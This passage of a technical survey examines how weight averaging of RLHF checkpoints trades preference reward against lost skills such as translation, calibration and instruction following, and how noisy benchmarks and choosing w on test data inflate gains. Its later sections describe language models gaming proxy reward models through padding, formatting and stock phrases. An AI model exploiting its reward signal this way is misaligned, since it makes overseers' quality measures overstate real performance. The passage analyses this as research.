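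The merging methods differ too. The Zephyr models that GPT-4 judged used different mixing ratios for different layers, chosen to keep the alignment score high. Lu and colleagues used the same ratio throughout, and their DARE and TIES merges discarded some of the weight changes. Their linear merge, the closest to uniform averaging, had the lowest AlpacaEval score of the three merges on every model.

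The judges are a less likely explanation. Lin and colleagues don't mention adjusting AlpacaEval for length, and unadjusted win rates favor long answers. Preference training usually makes answers longer, and averaging with θ0 would probably shorten them again. An unadjusted win rate should therefore have made the Zephyr merges look worse than the originals, but the merges did slightly better.

The results may also differ because the models lost different amounts of capability in alignment training. OpenLLaMA-3B's loss was severe, especially in translation, so a merge could recover a lot. The Qwen models lost hardly anything on average, and giving up preference to recover half a point is a poor trade even if the trade-off curve has the same shape. Running a full sweep of w on both pairs of checkpoints, with the same benchmarks and judges, would settle most of these questions, and both teams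 already have the checkpoints.

### WARP

Google DeepMind also built averaging into its training, but kept the final step of averaging with the starting model. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author also led *Rewarded soups*, describes the method. Each round has three stages.

1. Several copies of the starting model go through reinforcement learning separately. A KL penalty ties each copy to a moving average of its own weights instead of to the fixed starting model.
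2. Spherical interpolation merges the copies into one model.
3. A further average combines that merged model with the model that began the round.

Each update in stage 1 mixes the current model's weights into the moving average at a weight of 1%. The original weights make up about 37% of the average after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500, so the penalty keeps the model close to the original at first and later lets it move further away.

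The spherical merge in stage 2 avoids the shrinkage that plain averaging causes. If two runs change the weights by the same distance in unrelated directions, the average of their changes is only 71% as long as each one. Spherical interpolation keeps the full length, and stage 3 then sets the model's distance from its starting point.

Stage 3 is plain averaging with a mixing weight w. The starting model is the supervised checkpoint in the first round and an intermediate model from the previous round after that, so later rounds average back toward a model that has had some preference training. After the last round, Ramé and colleagues draw the whole curve by averaging the final merged model with the original supervised checkpoint.

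They tested this on Gemma 7B, using a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. They measured each model's reward and its KL divergence from the supervised checkpoint, aiming for high reward and low divergence. At the same divergence, the averaged models from the first round had higher reward than models from partway through an ordinary REINFORCE run, and further rounds improved the tradeoff.

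Ramé and colleagues therefore got a good result from averaging on the measures where a KL penalty should do best. The gap shows how far real training falls short of the theoretical optimum. But their method also uses the moving penalty and the merged copies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging with θ0. The method also needs several reinforcement-learning runs per round, and they acknowledge that this takes a lot of compute.

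The KL axis measures how much the model's answers have changed, not whether it has kept its other skills, so it doesn't measure the alignment tax either. Ramé and colleagues also report that their Gemma models outperform other open models, but any of the three stages could explain that result. Their work is stronger evidence for averaging as one part of a training recipe than for a single average after ordinary RLHF.

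Later methods average weights during training. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) uses averaged weights as the reference model for the KL penalty. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges the models from successive rounds of DPO into the reference model for the next round. Neither method averages the finished model with θ0.

### How large the tax is in recent training

The large losses in this literature come from older or smaller models. InstructGPT scored 12.7 BLEU points lower in zero-shot translation after PPO than its supervised version did. When Lu and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models from 2024, the largest loss in any category was 3.3 points. Plausible reasons for the difference include better training data, gentler training settings, and the choice of tests, since Lu and colleagues didn't measure translation quality.

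There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026, and much of it concerns reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers instead of human preferences. The corrected results from Raj and colleagues, for example, show a large gain on exam questions and a negligible loss in coding. Calibration seems to be an exception to the trend toward smaller capability losses. It was much worse in the finished Gemma-3-12B than in the pretrained model that Hu and colleagues merged it with, although the difference includes the effect of instruction tuning.

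The most controlled study suggests that instruction tuning may now cause more of the capability loss. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints during training. They trained some copies of these checkpoints on written solutions to math problems, and other copies of the same checkpoints with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. They tested the copies on six general benchmarks unrelated to math.

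Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model left the general scores almost unchanged. Supervised training lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Training on about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one didn't prevent the loss, nor did following supervised training with reinforcement learning, as in the standard pipeline.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the damage often attributed to reinforcement learning comes largely from the supervised stage before it, but their experiment doesn't establish this for RLHF. They used only math data in the supervised stage and trained until the model stopped improving, which is harsher than one pass over varied conversations. A correct math answer is also a much narrower target than a human preference, and a 1-billion-parameter model may not behave like a large one.

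They also tested a form of averaging. At each step, they computed one update from reinforcement learning and another from supervised training, starting from the same weights, and applied the mean of the two. If the updates are u and v, the result is

$$\theta + \frac{u+v}{2} = \frac{(\theta+u)+(\theta+v)}{2},$$

which is the same as training two copies for one step and averaging their weights equally. The resulting model kept its general skills about as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. It also had the best chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts among the methods that used one written solution per problem. Its accuracy on a single attempt was lower, however, than with either kind of training alone.

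If supervised training causes most of the loss in a modern pipeline, averaging θ0 with θ1 can do little about it, because both checkpoints come after that stage. In a hypothetical case, a pretrained model scores 60 on a benchmark, θ0 scores 54 and θ1 scores 53. If the averaged models' scores fall on a straight line between those of θ0 and θ1, averaging recovers at most one of the seven lost points. Recovering more would require averaged models that score well above that line, or an average that includes the pretrained model.

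## Which skills return first as the supervised or base model gets more weight

A trade-off curve for one benchmark doesn't show whether all the lost skills return together. If reading comprehension returned quickly as θ0's share grew but translation returned slowly, a small share of θ0 might be enough for a user who needs reading comprehension and of little use to one who needs translation. Comparing skills requires a common scale, because a BLEU point and an F1 point measure different things.

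### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction is the share of a skill's loss that an averaged model regains:

$$\frac{S_k(w) - S_k(1)}{S_k(0) - S_k(1)},$$

where S_k(w) is the score on skill k at mixing weight w. It is 0% at θ1 and 100% at θ0. If every score moved in a straight line between the two, the fraction would be 1 − w, so a model with w = 0.8 would regain 20% of each loss. A skill that regains more than this returns early. The formula also works when lower scores are better, as with calibration error, because the top and bottom both change sign.

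Here is an invented example with two skills:

| Skill | θ0 | θ1 | Average, w = 0.8 | Points regained | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 30 | 20 | 23 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Reading | 60 | 56 | 58 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Translation regains more points, but reading returns faster.

The measure is unreliable when a skill has lost little or nothing, because the formula then divides by a number at or near zero. Suppose reading had fallen only from 60 to 59.8. If chance put the averaged model's score half a point above or below 59.8, the recovery fraction would be 250% or −250%. If the skill improved in training, the denominator is negative, and the fraction measures how much of the gain averaging has undone.

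Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.67% on BBH, a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks, before instruction tuning and 53.72% after. A merge with w = 0.9 scored 55.51%, which gives a recovery fraction of about −3,600%. The fraction is meaningful only when the loss from tuning is several times larger than the noise, so it isn't useful for most of the Qwen team's category results.

### What the OpenLLaMA-3B curves show

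Lin and colleagues plotted reading comprehension, translation and common sense separately, each against reward. An averaged model has the same reward in all three plots, so readers could in principle match its points across them and calculate the fraction of each lost skill it recovers. But Lin and colleagues didn't publish the scores behind the plots or rank the skills. Their closest comment is that mixing ratios show "similar trends" on different benchmarks.

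Common sense can't be ranked because its scores span only 1.4 percentage points and rose during training before they fell, so the score may have dropped only slightly from θ0 to θ1, or even risen. The plots support the claim that reading comprehension and translation both improve as θ0's share grows, but they don't show which returns first.

In the published scores for both merged Zephyr models, reading comprehension rose by more points than translation or common sense. But without scores for the supervised checkpoints, it's impossible to tell whether reading comprehension recovered faster or had fallen further to begin with.

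The order in which skills decline during training doesn't tell us the order in which averaging restores them, because averaging doesn't run training backwards. Translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common sense fell only later, so reversing training would restore common sense first, but averaging might not. Suppose training first moves one parameter from 0 to 1, which harms translation, and then moves another from 0 to 1, which harms reading. Going back through the saved checkpoints would restore reading first. Averaging with w = 0.8 on the RLHF model sets both parameters to 0.8, so both skills start to return at once, and the skill whose score is more sensitive to its parameter returns faster.

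The overall share of θ0 doesn't determine the recovery either. When Lin and colleagues divided the network into six or nine separately weighted parts instead of three, keeping the same average mixing weight, reward rose and reading comprehension fell. They attribute this to overfitting, since the method chooses the weights to maximize reward.

### Merging the pretrained model with the finished one

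The fullest set of scores comes from Hu and colleagues, who first posted their study in October 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. They merged pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Their "instruction-tuned" models are the finished ones, after all post-training. In terms of the pretrained weights θ_pre, the two kinds of average are

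$$\text{from } \theta_{\text{pre}}:\quad \theta_{\text{pre}} + w(\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{pre}}) + w(\theta_1 - \theta_0),$$

$$\text{from } \theta_0:\quad \theta_{\text{pre}} + (\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{pre}}) + w(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

At w = 0.5, averaging with the pretrained model removes half of both the supervised tuning and the preference tuning, while averaging with the supervised model keeps all of the supervised tuning. This study averages with the pretrained model, so S_k(0) is that model's score, and a "loss" includes the effects of both tuning stages.

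The largest loss was in calibration. To measure it, Hu and colleagues used expected calibration error, which groups a model's answers by confidence and averages the gap within each group:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with tuning, while accuracy hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions with up to ten options each, the calibration errors of seven Gemma and Qwen models rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 to between 0.33 and 0.66.

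Accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed much less. It fell by more than a point in only two of these models, the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, so only these two allow a comparison of how accuracy and calibration recover. The table shows the fraction of each loss that spherical merges of the 12B model recovered, calculated from the published scores.

| w | Straight line | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration | GPQA calibration | BBH calibration |
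|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 64% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 91% | 27% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 134% | 36% | 42% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 168% | 53% | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy returned well before calibration, which stayed fairly close to the straight line. The 27B model recovered them in the same order, regaining 125% of its lost accuracy and 31% of its lost calibration at w = 0.9.

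A recovered fraction above 100% means the merged model beat the pretrained model too. The merged 12B model peaked at 44.3%, compared with 42.4% for the pretrained model and 39.8% for the finished one. Hu and colleagues report gains of more than 4 points over the finished model. The gains over the better parent were smaller, at 1.9 points for the 12B model and 2.5 for the 27B model. They are probably real as well, since MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and each score therefore has a standard error of about 0.45 points.

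### What the same merges gave up

Most skills in the study improved with tuning, and merging reduces those gains. The next table gives the share of each gain that the merged model lost at w = 0.5. IFEval measures instruction following, and the math questions are the hardest level of the MATH competition set.

| Model | IFEval | Competition math | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 32% | 17% |
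| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 60% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 77% | no real gain |

Instruction following declined first in three of the four models, and math did in the other. BBH reasoning declined least in the models where tuning had improved it.

Hu and colleagues also extended the line past the finished Gemma-3-12B, to values of w above 1, but this didn't help. IFEval fell from 77.1% to 75.4% at w = 1.1 and to 10.3% at w = 2, where the math score was 0.6%. Calibration kept getting worse too.

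### A suspicious jump near the finished model

A spherical merge of Llama-3.1-8B with w = 0.7 scored 33.0% on GPQA, against 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the finished one. Its calibration error was 0.065, against 0.320 for the finished model, a recovery fraction of 97%. But it scored 28.8% on IFEval, against 73.0% for the finished model, so it had lost most of its ability to follow instructions.

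Nearly all of this change happened in the last tenth of the path:

| Llama-3.1-8B | w = 0.8 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA calibration error | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| IFEval (%) | 32.5 | 39.2 | 73.0 |

Either the finished Llama is unusually sensitive to small changes in its weights, or something else changed between the last two columns, possibly the prompt format. Developers train finished models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and test software can add these markers to benchmark questions or leave them out. If the software added them for the finished model but not for the merges, part of the apparent recovery would come from the prompts. Hu and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's standard settings but don't say whether every model received the same markers. Gemma-3-12B's score on a toxicity test also jumps at the same point.

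The Qwen2.5-7B scores also suggest inconsistent testing. Plain and spherical averages of that model have almost identical accuracy on MMLU-Pro at every w, yet their IFEval scores diverge wildly:

| w | Plain average (%) | Spherical average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| 0.4 | 27.0 | 44.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.6 | 32.7 | 53.4 |

Instruction following is unlikely to collapse, return and collapse again as the weights change smoothly. Rerunning every merge and both parent models with identical prompts would show how much of the Llama recovery is real.

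If calibration is the only concern, temperature scaling is a simpler remedy. It divides the model's raw output scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If the scores of two options differ by 4, the model is 98% confident in the higher one. Dividing the scores by 4 reduces the gap to 1 and the confidence to 73%, but the model still picks the same answer.

Hu and colleagues object that this needs labeled examples for each task, can't raise accuracy and doesn't improve open-ended writing. Those objections are fair, but Hu and colleagues don't test it against merging. Used for multiple-choice questions, it would leave the finished model's instruction following intact, unlike merging.

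### Diversity

Finished models tend to give much the same answer every time in open-ended writing, a counterpart to their overconfidence. Hu and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B merges on part of NoveltyBench, which counts how many distinct ideas a model produces and scores their usefulness. The pretrained model's output was varied but diffuse, while the finished model's was useful but repetitive. Some merges were both varied and useful, but the paper shows this only in a plot, so recovery fractions aren't available.

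SimBench tests a related skill, predicting how a group of people's answers will be distributed. The best merge scored 20.4, the finished model 18.2 and the pretrained model 7.7. Post-training had already improved this score overall, so the merge added a small further gain rather than recovering a lost skill.

These merges undo both stages of tuning, so they don't show how much diversity could be restored by averaging θ0 with θ1. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the stages separately by sampling ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and counting how often all ten fell into one group of similar answers. For the model family that includes Zephyr, this happened on 0.0% of questions after pretraining, 1.5% after supervised tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell from 1.175 to 1.055 and then to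 0.776 over the same stages.

By these figures, about 70% of the fall in entropy came from preference training. That drop happened between θ0 and θ1, so averaging the two could in principle reverse it, whereas most of the general knowledge loss that Bansal and colleagues found came from the supervised stage. But Liu didn't test any merges, and the problem varies a lot between models, with all ten answers falling into one group on 28.5% of questions for Qwen3-14B and only 0.5% for Tulu-3.

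### Long-context skill

Another report of a lost skill returning quickly comes from a released model. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how a 3-billion-parameter model lost some of its ability to use long documents and regained it through averaging. The order of training matters here:

1. Pretraining, on about 11 trillion tokens.
2. Long-context training, on 100 billion tokens, with texts of up to 64,000 tokens.
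3. Reasoning training, on about 140 billion tokens of worked solutions.
4. Supervised tuning.
5. Preference training with APO, a variant of DPO, on examples of up to 24,000 tokens.

After preference training, the model did better at math, coding and chat but worse on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. Hugging Face traced the drop mainly to the reasoning stage and partly to the short preference examples. The team averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints into a soup, then averaged the soup with an earlier checkpoint that still handled long texts well. The mixture, 90% soup and 10% earlier checkpoint, matched the pretrained model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

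Taken at face value, Hugging Face's RULER result is a recovery fraction of about 100% at w = 0.9, ten times what linear interpolation would predict. MMLU-Pro accuracy returned about as quickly in the 27B Gemma model. However, Hugging Face reports no RULER scores from before the merge or for other ratios, and averaging the preference-tuned checkpoints with each other may also have contributed to the recovery.

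The earlier checkpoint came from mid-training, before supervised tuning, rather than being the supervised checkpoint θ0. Much of the damage to long-context skill happened in the reasoning stage, so θ0 presumably had that damage too, and averaging it with θ1 could have restored only the skill lost in preference training. For long-context skill, the choice of checkpoint probably mattered more than the choice of w.

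### Choosing w on the test questions

When w is chosen for having the best score in a sweep, that score tends to overstate its accuracy, just as it does when picking the best of several training runs. If nine merges were equally good and each score had an independent random error of about 1 point, the highest score would average about 1.5 points above the merge's true accuracy, and that excess would disappear on new questions.

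GPQA is small enough for this to matter. All the scores in the study are multiples of 1/1,192, which suggests 1,192 questions. For an accuracy of 33%, the standard error would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{1192}} = 0.0136,$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. But GPQA comes in three nested sets, with 198, 448 and 546 questions, and these add up to exactly 1,192. If Hu and colleagues pooled all three, they counted 198 questions three times and another 250 twice. Repeated questions add no new information, so the 1,192 results are worth only about 493 independent ones. That raises the standard error to 2.1 points.

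The Llama merge beat the pretrained model by 1.5 points and the finished model by 3.9. If the errors were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about 3 points. All three models answered the same questions, which reduces the standard error, to about 2.1 points if their results have a correlation of 0.5. The gain over the pretrained model would still be less than one standard error, and the gain over the finished model just under two. The fall in calibration error, from 0.320 to 0.065, is far too large to be sampling error.

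These calculations assume that Hu and colleagues fixed w = 0.7 in advance, but it was the best of nine weights. The nine merges averaged 31.8%, only 0.3 points above the pretrained model, and the best was 1.2 points above that average. Given the spread of the nine scores, luck alone would put the best about 1.1 points above the average. The three highest scores come from neighboring weights, 0.7 to 0.9, which could reflect a real trend. But neighboring merges are similar models answering the same questions, so luck affects their scores in mostly the same way.

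The published scores allow a rough check on the size of this bias. The table shows the GPQA gain over the better parent, in percentage points, for spherical merges of the four largest models when w is chosen by MMLU-Pro score instead of GPQA score.

| Model | w chosen on GPQA | Gain | w chosen on MMLU-Pro | Gain on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
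| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The average gain falls from 1.2 points to 0.7. The gain is still positive in all four models, which is mildly encouraging, but each gain is smaller than its standard error. The table also casts doubt on the claim by Hu and colleagues that the best w for GPQA settles around 0.4 to 0.5 as models grow, since the best w was 0.2 for the 12B Gemma model and 0.7 for the 27B one.

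In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) chose which version of a 135-million-parameter model to release based on an even smaller gain. Li averaged the pretrained model with its supervised version, without any preference training, and compared the versions' mean accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Share of supervised model | Six-task mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4141 |
| 0.25 | 0.4138 |
| 0.5 | 0.4147 |
| 0.75 | 0.4133 |
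| 0.875 | 0.4150 |
| 1 | 0.4137 |

The best mean score, at a mixing weight of 0.875, was 0.0012 above the supervised model's. The sizes of the six test sets imply a standard error of about 0.0043 for each mean, more than three times that improvement. The worst score in the table is at the adjacent weight, 0.75, as one would expect from noise. Recovery fractions are useless here because supervised tuning had lowered the mean score by only 0.0003, so they come to about 370% at 0.875 and −130% at 0.75.

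Li acknowledges the selection bias and doesn't claim a significant gain. He values averaging because it produces more candidates with little compute and helps him avoid releasing a slightly worse model. He didn't test chat quality when choosing, so the released model could be worse at chat, which supervised tuning was meant to improve.

### Comparing the recommended ratios

The recommended ratios look inconsistent, partly because they refer to different pairs of checkpoints.

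| Source | Checkpoint at w = 0 | Checkpoint at w = 1 | Recommended w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | supervised | preference-tuned | 0.2 as printed, probably 0.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | pretrained | finished | 0.5 |
| Hugging Face | mid-training | soup of preference-tuned models | 0.9 |
| Li | pretrained | supervised | 0.875 |

If the probable reading of Lin and colleagues is right, three of the four settings keep at least 80% of the later model. The fourth is the default of 0.5, which Hu and colleagues based mainly on exam accuracy. At 0.5, Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score falls from 77.1% to 47.5%, and Llama's from 73.0% to 23.7%. Even if inconsistent prompts exaggerate Llama's drop, 0.5 is a poor default for an assistant that has to follow instructions.

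All four recommendations are based at least partly on the same tests that measured the benefit. The GPT-4 comparison by Lin and colleagues comes closest to an independent check, because they reused α = 0.2 from earlier experiments instead of searching again with GPT-4 as the judge. But they still used the same skill benchmarks.

Testing the choice of w on held-out data would require two sets of questions for each skill, one for choosing w and one for reporting the result. Repeated questions, such as those in GPQA's nested sets, would have to stay in the same set. The preference prompts would need the same kind of split. The team would also have to set the rule for choosing w in advance, for example by deciding to take the w that recovers the most reading and translation performance while keeping at least 90% of the preference gain.

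Detecting small gains requires large test sets. If exactly one of two models is right on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.2/n). A gain of 1.5 points reaches two standard errors only with about 3,600 questions, and GPQA has 546.

To support a claim that one w suits untested skills, a team needs a stricter split, choosing w on some skills and reporting results on others. Tuning on one skill can fail to carry over to another. Lin and colleagues tuned layer-by-layer ratios on reading comprehension and got poor results on common sense. Recommending a w for other people's models would also require new pairs of checkpoints, because even a very large test set can't show how much the best w varies between training runs.

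## Whether a reward-model score can stand for alignment

Any rule for choosing w, such as keeping 90% of the preference gain, depends on how that gain is measured. On the OpenLLaMA-3B plots, the alignment axis is almost certainly the score from the reward model used in training. But "alignment" could mean at least three things:

- **Proxy reward** is the score that training pushed up.
- **Human preference** is which of two answers people choose when they compare them.
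- **Safe and honest behavior** covers things like refusing dangerous requests, avoiding hateful text and telling the truth, including when people would like a worse answer better.

These measures can disagree. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, for example, lowered its truthfulness scores but barely changed how much labelers liked it.

A reward model can also be good at one part of alignment and bad at another. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested a small reward model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons. The model picked the answer people preferred in 65.8% of the helpfulness pairs but only 38.6% of the harmlessness pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, and with 500 pairs in each test, the harmlessness score is too far below that to be chance. If the model learned from both kinds of comparison, it may have learned to favor whichever answer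 did more of what the user asked, which people like for ordinary requests and dislike for harmful ones. The OpenLLaMA-3B axis combines helpfulness and harmlessness in a single number, so it wouldn't show a mistake like this.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Training a language model against a reward model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for large numbers of human labels. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either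 PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. This is overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

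where α reflects the early gains and β how strongly the proxy's errors eat into them. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then held up at n = 60,000. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000, even the larger proxies were barely better than chance.

One of their results bears directly on Pareto fronts. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward that a model reached at a given KL divergence, but it didn't measurably raise the gold reward there. Anyone plotting proxy reward against KL would have concluded that the penalty improved the trade-off. The WARP results use the same kind of plot. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.)

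The problem persists in recent experiments. Fu and Xue ran PPO on TinyLlama-1.1B with an ordinary reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The proxy reward trended upward, while the gold reward, scored by a larger reward model, rose early and then collapsed. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the gold model can't detect biases they share from that data, and the gap between proxy reward and actual quality may have been wider than measured.

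*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in DPO-style methods too, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward, and the reinforcement-learning formula above fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### How far the preference data can take a model

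Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average improvement in quality can be at most

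$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good.

For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 8.7. Doubling the data raises the limit by only about 4%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

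This gives a rough way to judge whether the OpenLLaMA-3B endpoint might be overoptimized. Lin and colleagues used best-of-32 sampling in each round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 for n = 32. If the model learned to reproduce each round's winners perfectly, two rounds would amount to best-of-1,024 sampling, and ten rounds would amount to taking the best of about 10¹⁵ samples, with a KL divergence of 33.7. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of only about 13.3.

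Fine-tuning on 2,048 answers per round is far from perfect imitation, so the true divergence was probably much lower, though Lin and colleagues don't report it. But ten rounds is enough optimization that θ1 could plausibly be past the point where real quality peaks.

### Length bias and accuracy tests

Language models can exploit a reward model in simple ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases among the patterns they exploit. The paper's remedy is to update part of the reward model throughout training, using the language model's internal activations. Adding this to a standard reinforcement-learning method raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 5.2% to 8.0%, but length-controlled win rates by only 2.9% to 6.1%. Some of the raw gain therefore seems to come from longer answers,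 even though the method was designed to reduce this kind of exploitation.

Penalizing length during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, so a 3-billion-parameter model calls for particular caution.

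Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. It is less clear whether this accuracy predicts the result of training against the reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss.

Fu and Xue trained a reward model containing several parallel copies of some layers, called experts, and then averaged the experts into one. In the version that used six of the specialized experts at a time, the averaged reward model was more accurate than the original on all three sets of comparisons. In PPO it also led to a higher peak in gold reward, but the gold reward then declined, whereas with the original it generally kept rising. This is only one comparison, and the PPO runs used different data from the accuracy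 tests. Still, there is good reason to expect that higher accuracy won't always carry over to longer training, because held-out comparisons mostly contain the same kinds of answers as the training data, while optimization pushes a model toward answers unlike them.

### What proxy error does to an averaging curve

Some proxy error is harmless when comparing methods. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues show that a response with proxy reward x̂ then has an expected quality of

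$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has half the variance of the quality, two thirds of any gain in proxy reward is real. Correcting for this noise shrinks every model's gain by the same factor, so it can't change which model has the higher reward or whether a curve lies above or below the straight line joining its endpoints. But if this were the only kind of error, gold reward would never fall as proxy reward rose. It did fall in the experiments, so some of the error must change with optimization, which could distort an averaging curve.

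The formula for reinforcement learning shows one way this could happen. When weight changes are small, KL divergence grows with their square, so d is roughly proportional to w. Proxy reward also rises roughly in proportion to d. Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, put θ1 at d = 6, and set the proxy reward equal to d:

| w | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.79 |
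| 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.56 |

At w = 0.6, the averaged model has lost 40% of the proxy reward, but its gold reward is slightly higher than θ1's. A plot of proxy reward would therefore make averaging look much more harmful than it is.

This calculation assumes that averaged models follow the same path as models in training. They may not, because averaging doesn't reverse the training steps. The error depends on whether the exploit or the real improvement disappears first as θ0's share of the average grows.

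In the next invented example, θ1 gains 2 points of proxy reward over θ0, one from better answers and one from an exploit such as padding its answers. The last two columns show real quality in two scenarios, which differ only in how the averaged model earned its proxy reward. The rival might be a model trained with replay.

| Model | Benchmark | Proxy reward | Quality if the exploit fades | Quality if the exploit persists |
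|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| θ1 | 50 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average, w = 0.8 | 54 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Rival | 54 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

On the proxy plot, the averaged model scores 54 on the benchmark at a reward of 2.4, which is 1 point above the chord. It also beats the rival, which has the same benchmark score but a lower reward.

If the exploit fades quickly, the averaged model keeps all of θ1's real quality and regains 4 benchmark points. It is then 4 points above the chord, so averaging helps more than the proxy plot shows.

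If the averaged model still pads its answers as much as θ1, its real quality is only 1.4. The chord passes through 56 at that quality, so the averaged model is 2 points below it and worse than random routing between θ0 and θ1. Its ranking against the rival also reverses, because the rival has the same benchmark score and better answers. The proxy plot is the same in both scenarios.

Measuring answer length at each w would help show which scenario is closer to the truth, but the 196-token cap in the OpenLLaMA-3B tests makes this harder. If θ1 would normally write 400 tokens and an averaged model 250, both answers would be cut off at 196 tokens and look equally long. The cap stops a model from gaining reward by writing past the limit, though padding shorter answers could still increase the reward.

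Averaging with separate shares for different layers may be more likely to preserve exploits of the reward model. Lin and colleagues had θ1 answer training prompts, collected the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards and sampled about 2,000 of them. They then adjusted the shares to maximize the probability of those answers. Answers that the reward model overrates are especially likely to be among the highest scoring, so this procedure could select the mixture most likely to produce them.

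### The case for using reward anyway

Measuring reward takes far less work than collecting human preferences. Scoring nine averaged models on 1,000 prompts takes 9,000 passes through a reward model instead of 9,000 human comparisons. The score is also continuous, so it can show differences too small to change which of two answers wins. For RSF and PPO, reward is what training tried to increase, so it is a fair measure of how much of the training objective each remedy sacrifices.

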